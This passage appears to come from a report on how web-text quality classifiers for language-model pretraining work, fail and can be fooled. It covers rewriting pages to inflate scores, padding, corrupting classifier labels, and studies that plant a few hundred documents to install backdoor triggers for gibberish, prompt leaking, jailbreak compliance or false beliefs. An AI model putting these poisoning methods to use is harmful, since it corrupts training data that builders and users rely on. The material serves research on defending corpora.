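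For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B mark 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour the abstracts of technical papers. Running such a large model on all of FineWeb would have cost far too much, so they trained a small model to predict its marks. In the small model, an existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear formula turns those numbers into a score. The team trained the formula on 410,000 pages and tested it on the other 50,000. Its decisions about which pages to keep matched Llama's fairly well, with an F1 score of 82% (a measure that counts both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped pages). Scoring the whole corpus still took 6,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

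FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score at least 3 after rounding. Penedo and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu. Using FineWeb-Edu rather than FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The threshold of 3 was a compromise between performance on knowledge tests like these and on others such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage.

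### What the score measures

Suppose a classifier like DCLM's trains on equal numbers of good pages and ordinary web pages, which are called the bulk. For a page *x*, let p_good(*x*) be the chance of drawing it from the good set and p_bulk(*x*) the chance of drawing it from the bulk. Among training examples that look like *x*, the share that came from the good set is

score = p_good(*x*) ÷ (p_good(*x*) + p_bulk(*x*))

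Now let *r* be the ratio p_good(*x*)/p_bulk(*x*). Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p_bulk(*x*) gives

score = *r* ÷ (*r* + 1)

The score rises with *r*, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by *r*. Training on ten times as many bulk pages would change the formula to *r*/(*r* + 10), which lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged. Here *r* is the likelihood ratio from naive Bayes, applied to a whole page instead of a word. A real classifier only approximates the formula, which doesn't directly describe FineWeb-Edu's classifier because that one predicts a mark instead.

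A page can therefore score highly because pages like it are common in the good set or because they are rare on the web. The table shows an invented example.

| Kind of page | Share of good set | Share of web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanations | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary articles | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Chatty forum posts | 9% | 29% | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Shop pages and adverts | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 0.02 |

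A filter that keeps the top 1% of this web keeps only explanations, although most of the good set is ordinary articles. A model trained on that selection would probably predict ordinary articles poorly.

### Better benchmark scores, worse prediction of good text

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found this effect in real data. They trained small models (350 million parameters) on stricter and stricter selections from a large web crawl, using five good sets. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and how well it predicted the text of the good set.

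Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. As selection got stricter, models predicted the good set better at first and then worse, except when the good set was ARC-Easy itself. When the good set was OpenOrca (a collection of instructions and answers) or KnowledgePile (text on specialist subjects), some strict selections produced models that predicted it worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl did.

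The researchers then split KnowledgePile into tenths by classifier score. As selection became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, which most resembled the ordinary web. The classifier was in effect filtering the good set as well as the crawl. This seems to help with benchmarks, since fine-tuning a larger model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy score, while fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the whole set did not. The researchers also tried selecting web pages to match the good set's overall mix. With OpenOrca as the good set, models trained this way predicted it better than models trained on the classifier's selection, but scored lower on benchmarks.

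Nait Saada and colleagues concluded that quality filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and that small collections of excellent text are more useful for training a filter than for training a model. Li and colleagues had seen something similar when they mixed Wikipedia, books and other trusted sources into their training data. These sources improved models trained on weaker corpora, but when added to text selected by an early version of their classifier, they lowered the model's average score from 31.1 to 29.5.

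One of the experiments behind this conclusion is less convincing. Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca to select the best 20% of the crawl and treated this as an unlimited supply of good text. A model trained on it scored 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier with that 20% as its good examples, and a model trained on the top 1% of the new ranking scored 53.8%. They describe this as filtered text outperforming the good set, but their "good set" was a loosely filtered crawl, so the result may only mean that strict filtering works better than loose filtering.

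The gains could also come from selecting text that resembles the benchmarks. To test whether the classifier measures quality in a broader sense, the researchers made dirty corpora by scrambling the word order in some of the documents. A model trained on a cleaner corpus usually predicted a dirtier corpus better than a model trained on that dirtier corpus did. This pattern disappeared when the researchers sorted text by classifier score instead. They suggest that the classifier measures something closer to similarity of style or subject.

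### Rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia

If style affects scores this much, an author could raise a page's score without adding any information. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages as Wikipedia-style prose, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia that were trained on scores from other language models.

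| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Pages that newly reached 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, with marks from Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nvidia, with marks from Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses figures from the body of the paper; the abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. FineWeb-Edu's average score changed least of the three, but it did worst at the top of the scale, where it wrongly gave about 1% of the rewritten pages a score of 4. In a separate test, rewriting raised FineWeb-Edu's average score in all 26 subject areas.

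Part of the problem is the marks the classifier learned from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students mark each of 100 documents using the same instructions that Penedo and colleagues had given Llama. The students' marks averaged 0.77 points lower than a slightly newer Llama model's. But the researchers had picked documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary web pages. Lower human marks also don't prove that a page is bad for training, since Li and colleagues found that people's judgements of quality were of limited use for choosing training data.

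Better style may also make a page more useful for training. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One model's data included low-quality web pages, and the other's included Wikipedia-style rewrites of those pages. The rewrites raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 52.5 to 54.0, probably because rewriting removed errors and clutter, although the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues did not check the rewrites for accuracy and thought the rewriting might have lowered some scores by introducing false information.

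Tidier text can make better training data, so there is some basis for scoring tidy prose highly. But a false claim can be tidied in the same way as a true one, and neither type of classifier checks facts.

### Comparison with good-word attacks

Rewriting a page as an encyclopedia article resembles a good-word attack, since both leave the message the same. Adding 200 common words got every copy of Wittel and Wu's spam past SpamBayes, while rewriting got only about 6% of pages past FineWeb-Edu's classifier. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote each page only once and did not try to maximise its score. FineWeb-Edu's classifier is as public as FineWeb's rules, so an attacker could privately test thousands of versions of each page and would probably get more than 6% of pages through.

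Ordinary padding should also work on DCLM's classifier, though it would take more words on a longer page because fastText averages its weights. Suppose a page of 600 words has an average weight of −1, the filter requires an average of 1, and the attacker knows words with a weight of 4. Adding 400 of those words brings the average to exactly 1:

(600 × −1 + 400 × 4) ÷ 1,000 = 1

FineWeb-Edu's classifier uses an embedding model that can take in only 512 tokens, roughly the first page of a long document. If the pipeline scores only that part, as Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) did with their own classifier in *GAPERON*, an attacker would need to make only the opening look educational.

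Retraining worked against padded spam because padding became a sign of spam. A corpus builder can't treat encyclopedic prose as a sign of junk, because Wikipedia and many textbooks use it. The builder could give rewritten junk low scores and add it to the training examples, which might make the classifier rely more on content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not test this.

### Filtering too much

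Even when nobody is trying to fool a classifier, a stricter threshold can make the data worse. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, imitated OpenAI's GPT-3 filter. He trained a fastText classifier to tell OpenWebText2 from unfiltered Common Crawl, and used it to make six training sets by discarding between 41% and 93% of the documents. Like GPT-3's filter, his let some low-scoring documents through at random.

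Every set contained 40 gigabytes of text, so any difference had to come from which pages the filter kept. Gao trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 13 tasks. Average accuracy rose at first and then fell as the filter discarded more. The best setting varied by task, but the most heavily filtered set was almost never the best. OpenAI's own filter had discarded about 98.7% of its documents.

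Gao explained this with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The classifier scores pages on their likeness to OpenWebText2, as a stand-in for quality. That score mostly tracks quality when the filter discards only the worst pages, but when the filter is very strict, the pages it keeps are increasingly ones that resemble OpenWebText2 without being good.

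He tested this by measuring how much of each set resembled a collection of books. The share of book-like text stayed about level until the filter had discarded around 60% of documents, then fell sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier. If the filter recognised quality in general, stricter filtering should have raised the share of book-like text, because junk doesn't resemble books. Accuracy on tasks based on novels and medical papers also fell, but only after the matching kind of text had become rarer.

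Li and colleagues got better results from keeping 10% of documents than from keeping 15% or 20%, which seems to contradict Gao. The difference may come from the examples of good text used to train each classifier. Gao used OpenWebText2, which gave the worst results of any examples Li and colleagues tried. Better examples presumably let a filter be stricter before its scores stop predicting how useful a document is, but Li and colleagues tested nothing stricter than 10%, so their comparison can't show where their own classifier would start to do harm.

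Strict filters also leave less text. Su and colleagues estimated that, without near-duplicates, DCLM's selection contained about 1 trillion tokens and FineWeb-Edu 0.2 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion. Repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes, so a filter that gives the best results in a short experiment may be too strict for a full-sized model.

### Leaked exam questions

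Benchmark questions sometimes end up on the web with their answers, and a model trained on them may score well because it has memorized them. Godey and colleagues, at the French research institute Inria, suspected that quality classifiers were making such questions more common in training data. They mixed 35 questions and their answers from MMLU, GSM8K (school maths problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science) into 99,965 FineWeb documents, then ranked them all with four classifiers.

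DCLM's classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% would therefore retain all of these questions and discard 95% of everything else, making the questions 20 times as common in the training data. With the 10% threshold that Li and colleagues used, the questions would be 10 times as common. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them highly, though less consistently.

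Godey and colleagues think the training examples are responsible. OpenHermes and ELI5 are full of short questions with direct answers, like exams, and the marking instructions for FineWeb-Edu favour material useful in schools. They trained their own classifier on scores for accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, and it did not particularly favour the exam questions. The models they trained with it did worse on benchmarks than most competitors, but a language model judged their ordinary text to be better.

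They also searched the training data of two generations of OLMo, a family of open models. They found exact copies of about 1% of MMLU questions in the data for OLMo 1 and 24% in the data for OLMo 2, which included data selected by DCLM. Some matches were only generic wording, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" OLMo 2 scored 6.2 percentage points higher on the matched questions than on the rest, but an early version of the team's own model had the same gap, and Mistral 7B's was 5.4 points. The matched questions may be easier, or all of these models may have been trained on them.

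Li and colleagues had found little sign that leaked test questions explained their results. They searched their corpus for the last sentence of each MMLU question together with one of its answer options, and removed the matches. A model trained on the cleaned corpus scored 52.7% on MMLU, compared with 51.8% for one trained on the original. Their search would have missed reworded questions, but retraining is the more direct test because it measures the effect of removing leaked text.

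Together, these results show that the classifier makes leaked questions more common, but not that the leaks account for its high benchmark scores. An attacker who wanted a false claim to reach a training corpus could write it as a solved exam question, a format that DCLM's classifier ranks near the top.

### Two classifiers that rarely agree

Su and colleagues ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on the same 2021 Common Crawl snapshot. They found 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality.

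| Rated high quality by | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 1,152,821 | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu's only | 4,022,294 | 35.4% |
| DCLM's only | 6,184,540 | 54.4% |

FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers had only 368 sites in common among the 1,000 websites from which each selected the most documents. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favored dictionaries, encyclopedias and scientific sites, while DCLM's selected many more pages from blogs, film sites and fan fiction.

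Yet models trained on the two selections did almost equally well. In a comparison using 13 snapshots, the average benchmark score was 59.0 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 58.4 with DCLM's. This fits Nait Saada and colleagues' view that removing bad text matters most. If only one classifier had found the good pages, the other's very different selection should have produced a much worse model. The classifiers presumably agree much more about what to discard than about what to keep.

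Su and colleagues used the disagreement by combining three classifiers, DCLM's and the two from Nvidia. They ranked every document from 0 to 19 with each classifier and kept the document's highest rank. The combination classed 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for each classifier alone, and the average benchmark score was slightly higher, at 59.4.

The method keeps more text but makes the filter easier to fool, because a planted page needs a high rank from only one of the three classifiers. If the filter used the lowest rank instead, an attacker would have to get past all three, as with Ntoulas and colleagues' combined tests for web spam.

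Su and colleagues also stopped applying heuristic filters to pages that the classifiers rated highly, because they had found that the filters removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier considered good. Exempting these pages raised the MMLU score from 54.1 to 57.5 in one comparison. But an attacker whose page fools a classifier can then also avoid the rules about repetition and formatting.

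### Whose text the filters remove

Like C4's blocked-word list, quality classifiers remove some kinds of writing much more than others. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu contains a larger share of pages about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting tweets in African American English than one trained on FineWeb, but better at predicting Wikipedia and scientific papers.

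Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters by the people mentioned in the text. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from an August 2024 crawl and matched the names in them to a database of people's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

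| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked-word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as good examples | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as good examples | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

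The word list and the toxicity classifier removed more mentions of women, while the quality classifiers removed more mentions of men. Pornography partly explains why the first two removed more mentions of women. Among Western women, "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation in the sentences flagged as harmful, but it was not among the five most common in the full samples.

These figures describe who appears in the text, which may differ from who wrote it. They also cover only people in the database, which contains far more men than women and far more Westerners than others. The researchers trained their own two simple quality classifiers to imitate earlier filters, so the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers might behave differently.

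Stranisci and Hardmeier also checked whether quality filters remove harmful text. Their Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, according to their table (their text gives 93.5%). The OpenWebText-based one kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the harmful ones. Harmful sentences were more likely than average to pass each filter, so a builder who wants to remove abuse needs a separate filter for it.

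### Corrupting the classifier's own examples

All of these failures involve classifiers trained on examples nobody had tampered with. An attacker could also corrupt the examples, as Nelson and colleagues did with SpamBayes. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that attackers could exploit weak classifiers, but they tested only classifiers that were already trained. Godey and colleagues planted harmless triggers in the training data of their language models but did not alter their classifier's labels. None of these teams measured how many false labels it would take to make a quality classifier favour an attacker's pages.

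The more obvious way to attack DCLM's classifier is through its good examples, which include high-scoring ELI5 posts. Anyone with enough Reddit accounts can vote a post up, much as spammers used hijacked accounts to vote their mail out of the spam folder. Suppose an attacker gets 200 posts containing an unusual phrase into the roughly 200,000 good examples, where the phrase appears nowhere else. If one ordinary web page in 100,000 contains the phrase, it is 100 times as common in the good examples as on the web, and the classifier may learn to treat it as a strong sign of quality. The effect on a long page would be small unless the attacker repeated the phrase, because fastText averages its weights across the page.

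FineWeb-Edu's labels look harder to corrupt. Penedo and colleagues chose the 460,000 pages at random from one snapshot, so an attacker would need to control about one in every thousand of the snapshot's pages to supply 460 of them. The attacker would also need Llama to score those pages wrongly, and might achieve this by writing them to mislead it.

In either case, the attacker would have to act before the builder collected the examples. A personal spam filter that learned something false affected one inbox until the owner retrained the filter, whereas a quality classifier can be reused for years by people who had no part in building it. Su and colleagues used DCLM's classifier for Nemotron-CC, and it also filtered training data for OLMo 2, so a flaw in its examples could have affected all three corpora.

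## Training on the unfiltered web

Corpus builders filter the web because they expect a model to learn more from the pages they keep. Brown and colleagues filtered GPT-3's training data for this reason, after finding that lightly filtered Common Crawl was worse than curated collections. Gao later showed that a filter can be too strict, but even his loosest one discarded 41% of documents. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tried using no filter.

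Most filtering experiments fix the amount of computing and ask which data makes the best use of it. A builder who can afford to train on only a small part of the web should obviously pick a good part. Mohri and colleagues instead fixed the data and asked how good a model it could produce if computing were no object. For each dataset they trained models of many sizes for many lengths of time and took the best result:

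best loss = lowest loss over all model sizes and training lengths

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next.

### Everything against five filters

The team had far too few resources to train on all of Common Crawl many times over, so they used random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. The samples came from the 240-trillion-token pool that Li and colleagues had collected for DCLM. That pool covers Common Crawl up to the end of 2022. A tool had already extracted the text from the HTML, but nobody had removed any pages for low quality.

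The team applied five filters to the smallest sample. The first three are single rules from the DCLM pipeline. The fourth combines all of the pipeline's heuristic filters (a reconstruction of RefinedWeb), and the fifth is the full pipeline, including the quality classifier.

| Filter | Text kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
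| Not too repetitive | 45.3% | 304 million |
| In English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 million |
| Full DCLM pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

The models in the study had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. In most runs, the model trained on the same text repeatedly, and the team tuned each model to cope with this. They measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (a collection of machine-written texts). C4 and FineWeb-Edu are themselves filtered, so any bias in this test should favour filtered training data.

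The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on filtered text. After 100 billion tokens, the version trained on the unfiltered sample was still improving, but it showed no sign of ever catching up with the versions trained on text from the four looser filters. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, and larger models did so sooner. The best loss in the comparison was 3.37, from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample.

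A loss of 3.37 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 29. That is poor by current standards, as expected from a model trained on so little text. Results on three easy question-answering benchmarks were much noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

The full DCLM pipeline left only 14 million tokens, which may seem too few for a fair test. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM text, which would normally take a sample of nearly 5 billion tokens to produce. Training on the 670 million unfiltered tokens still gave better results.

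Much of the text the filters removed was not junk in any ordinary sense. The English filter alone removed 72% of the sample, presumably mostly text in other languages. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from that text and how much from the English pages that the other rules reject.

### Adding junk on purpose

To test how much junk text a model can tolerate, the team generated two kinds. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters each and filled documents with them in random order. For the second, they shuffled the words within web documents that were not in the sample. They added up to eight times as much shuffled text as original text, which at the highest level left only about a tenth of the training data intact.

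Both kinds of junk hurt the 15-million-parameter model, but the larger the model, the less the random strings hurt it. A small share of random strings, 20% of the sample, even helped slightly, perhaps by discouraging memorisation.

After about 11 billion tokens of training, 330-million-parameter models given extra shuffled documents overtook the one trained on the original sample alone. The exception was the model given the most shuffled text, which was still behind when the team stopped at 100 billion tokens, though they expected it to catch up.

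Shuffled text is useful because it still shows which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues give the example of "The capital of France is Paris", which links France with Paris in any order. The shuffled documents also came from outside the sample, so they contained words and names that the model would otherwise have seen less often or not at all. The result shows that a model can learn something from badly damaged text, but not that it can benefit from text that contains no information.

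The researchers suggest that a large model can learn junk separately from good text, while a small one has to share its limited capacity between them. They proved a version of this for a much simpler model, which multiplies its input by a matrix of rank *r*. The rank acts as a number of slots, each of which can learn one kind of text. If σ² is the error that comes from leaving a kind of text unlearned, then

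extra error of the best model = sum of all the σ² values except the *r* largest

Suppose there are two kinds of good text, with σ² values of 5 and 3, and junk with a value of 4. A model with two slots learns the first kind of good text and the junk, which leaves an error of 3 on the second kind of good text. A model with three slots learns all three, so the junk doesn't increase its error on the good text.

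Companies often want a small model because it is cheaper to run, and junk in the training data still harms small models. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work on artificial data in which junk greatly reduced how much knowledge a model could store.

### A thousand times the largest training run

A 670-million-token sample is a tiny fraction of the web, so the team repeated the comparison between everything and RefinedWeb with larger samples. For each model size, they measured how many passes over the sample it took for training on everything to beat the best loss achievable with RefinedWeb. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model never beat that loss on the 10-billion-token sample. The number of passes needed rose with the size of the sample and fell with the size of the model.

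They extended this pattern to all 240 trillion tokens twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for DeepSeek V4, and once assuming four passes over the data. In both cases, training on everything would overtake training on RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations (additions and multiplications).

OpenAI used nearly 10²⁷ operations to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Bhatia (2026) in *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*, a New York Times article in Italian translation. OpenAI called this its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The crossing point, 10³⁰ operations, is about 1,000 times larger. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that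 rate, a training run would reach the crossing point in about four years.

The close agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because they imply very different training runs. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens operations. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on about 40 passes over the web. With four passes, the same computing would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Both estimates also extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large, and the whole of Common Crawl contains many more duplicates than a small random sample does.

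RefinedWeb is also a fairly loose filter. The team did not estimate when training on everything would overtake training on data from the full DCLM pipeline at web scale, or on a modern mixture that includes rephrased pages and other machine-written data. They tested only standard "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token, and did not fine-tune them.

### The best filter depends on the budget

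*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to have found the opposite. It compared ten passes over DCLM's filtered text with one pass over RefinedWeb, which is ten times as large, so both models trained on the same number of tokens. Training on the filtered text gave better results at every computing budget tested.

This worked only after they adjusted weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. The table shows the average score on 22 tasks for a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM text, at different levels of repetition.

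| Passes over the data | Normal weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

Repeating training text always reduces performance somewhat, but doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost from ten passes. The remaining loss was smaller than the gain from using better text.

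The two findings are compatible because Fang and colleagues made only one pass over the larger corpus. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, the unfiltered text usually won only after several passes, when repetition had made the filtered text even less useful. Fang and colleagues expected this, writing that if data were much scarcer than computing, repeating DCLM's text many times would probably do worse than repeating RefinedWeb a couple of times.

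Goyal, Maini and colleagues had already found such a reversal in models that match images with captions (*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, 2024). They compared training on 128 million image–caption pairs with training on the best tenth of those pairs, as chosen by a popular filter. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the filtered set was ahead by 7.5 percentage points. After about 450 million, the unfiltered set took the lead. By then, training had gone through the filtered set about 35 times and the unfiltered set three or four times.

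They modelled this by assuming that an example becomes less useful each time the model sees it:

usefulness after *k* repeats = usefulness at first × (½)^(*k*/τ)

Here τ is the number of repeats that halves an example's usefulness. If a good example starts out four times as useful as a poor one, then after 2τ repeats it is no more useful than a poor one the model hasn't seen, and from then on the builder should include the poor one. A builder with little computing power never repeats its data that many times, so it should filter strictly.

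*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates how fast the filter on a language model's training data should loosen as the computing budget grows. The researchers ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark tasks and looked for the best share to keep at each budget. When they selected from a version of RefinedWeb, that share grew in proportion to the budget raised to the power of 0.14, and would reach 10% at 10²³ operations. When they selected from Nemotron-CC, the power was 0.25 and the share at the same budget was 30%.

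Extending those two lines to 100% shows how fragile such forecasts are. A builder would stop selecting from RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations, but from Nemotron-CC at about 10²⁵, well below the budget for GPT-6 Astra. Both corpora had already been through other filters, so neither figure is a forecast for the raw web.

Builders can also give better documents more copies, as Fang and colleagues did. They cut a set of 280 billion tokens to 138 billion and trained 7-billion-parameter models on the results. A sample chosen without regard to quality scored 34.1. Keeping only the best documents scored 40.4, whether the models were trained on each one about three times or five times, and a sliding scale of up to five copies scored 41.2. Mohri and colleagues gave every document equal weight, so they did not test whether keeping every document and repeating the good ones more often would beat both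 of their options.

For now, most builders have good reason to filter. Based on Mohri and colleagues' percentages, RefinedWeb's rules would leave about 31 trillion of the pool's 240 trillion tokens before duplicates are removed, about twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1.

### False text that looks like good text

Mohri and colleagues distinguished strange text from wrong text and did not expect models to withstand every kind of bad data. A string of random letters is strange, but it doesn't affect what a model should predict after "The capital of France is". Enough pages that continue the sentence with "Copenhagen" would teach the model the wrong capital.

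In one of their own tests, models trained with extra shuffled documents predicted ordinary web text better on average, but lost that advantage on the very first token of a document. Before the first token, a model can't tell whether the document is shuffled, so what it learned from the shuffled ones interferes with its prediction. After a few words it can tell. The proof about slots also assumes that the model can always tell one kind of input from another. But someone who plants a false claim will try to make the page look just like a reliable one.

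The researchers argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. They searched for documents with keywords from MMLU exam questions in four subjects, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most did neither. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In world religions, the averages were 5.89 and zero.

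This small check covers textbook facts, which few people have any reason to falsify, and it measures how often errors occur when nobody is trying to cause them. An attacker can choose which question to target. Three planted pages on an astronomy question would typically have outnumbered the supporting pages the search found.

A second piece of theory in the paper helps to explain when a filter is useful against false text. It treats a model as taking a vote among the training examples most similar to the question. Let *p* be the share of those examples with the right answer, *c* the share of correct examples that the filter keeps, and *w* the share of wrong ones that it keeps. After filtering,

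share with the right answer = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *w*/*c*)

The table gives some invented cases.

| Right answers before | Correct examples kept | Wrong examples kept | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 10% | 99% |
| 30% | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

Even a good filter helps little when nearly all of the text is correct, as Mohri and colleagues believe is the case for Common Crawl. When an attacker has made wrong answers common on some narrow subject, a filter that can recognise them makes a large difference. But the filters in these experiments don't check facts, so they would probably keep a well-written false page as often as a true one (third row), or more often if the attacker had written it to score well on the classifier (fourth row).

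So even though these filters eventually stop helping with junk, a filter aimed at planted text may still be worth having. The experiments could not test this, since the team added only junk that made no claims. Their pool also ends before 2023, so it contains little machine-written text and few pages written with language models in mind. A larger model may be less affected by junk, but nothing in the results suggests that it would be unaffected by a plausible lie, and even 10³⁰ operations would not let it determine which of two equally well-written pages was true.

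## How many planted documents it takes to change a model

The junk in Mohri and colleagues' experiments had no purpose. Other researchers have measured how many planted documents it takes to teach a model one particular thing.

The first of these studies measured the planted documents as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which came from planted documents. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations, as companies do to turn a pretrained model into a chatbot. Three of their four attacks were backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when a chosen trigger phrase appears. The fourth, belief manipulation, needed no trigger.

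| Attack | What the model should learn | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Answer with gibberish | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeat its prompt, which may be private | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests | No measurable loss of safety |
| Belief manipulation | Prefer one product, or a false fact | Models favoured the planted answer more often |

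Zhang and colleagues used the gibberish attack to look for the smallest share of planted training data that works. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so they couldn't tell whether the number of planted documents mattered or their share of the training data. Large models look safe when planted text is measured as a share, because 0.1% of Llama 3.1's training data would be 15 billion tokens.

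### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. They pretrained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models read more clean text, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in total.

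The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. To measure this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss of 3.37 in Mohri and colleagues' comparison is a perplexity of 29. Random tokens are hard to predict, so their perplexity is very high. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

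| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model had the largest share of planted text but showed the weakest effect, the opposite of what we would expect if dilution weakened the attack. With 500 planted documents, all four model sizes ended between about 355 and 460. With 100, no model reliably learned the backdoor. In the two largest models, the backdoor appeared after training on roughly 100 to 125 planted documents, whether the data contained 250 or 500, which would explain why 100 was too few.

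Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text they train on. The trigger's rarity probably helps the attack too, because a larger corpus of ordinary text adds almost nothing that contradicts the planted documents. SpamBayes was easiest to mislead about rare words for a similar reason.

### Switching to German, and poisoned fine-tuning

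Souly and colleagues also tested a second backdoor, meant to make Pythia 6.9B, an open model, switch from English to German after the trigger. They resumed the model's pretraining from saved checkpoints and varied how much of the new data was planted. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples. Starting from a checkpoint a quarter of the way through the original training or from one near the end made no difference.

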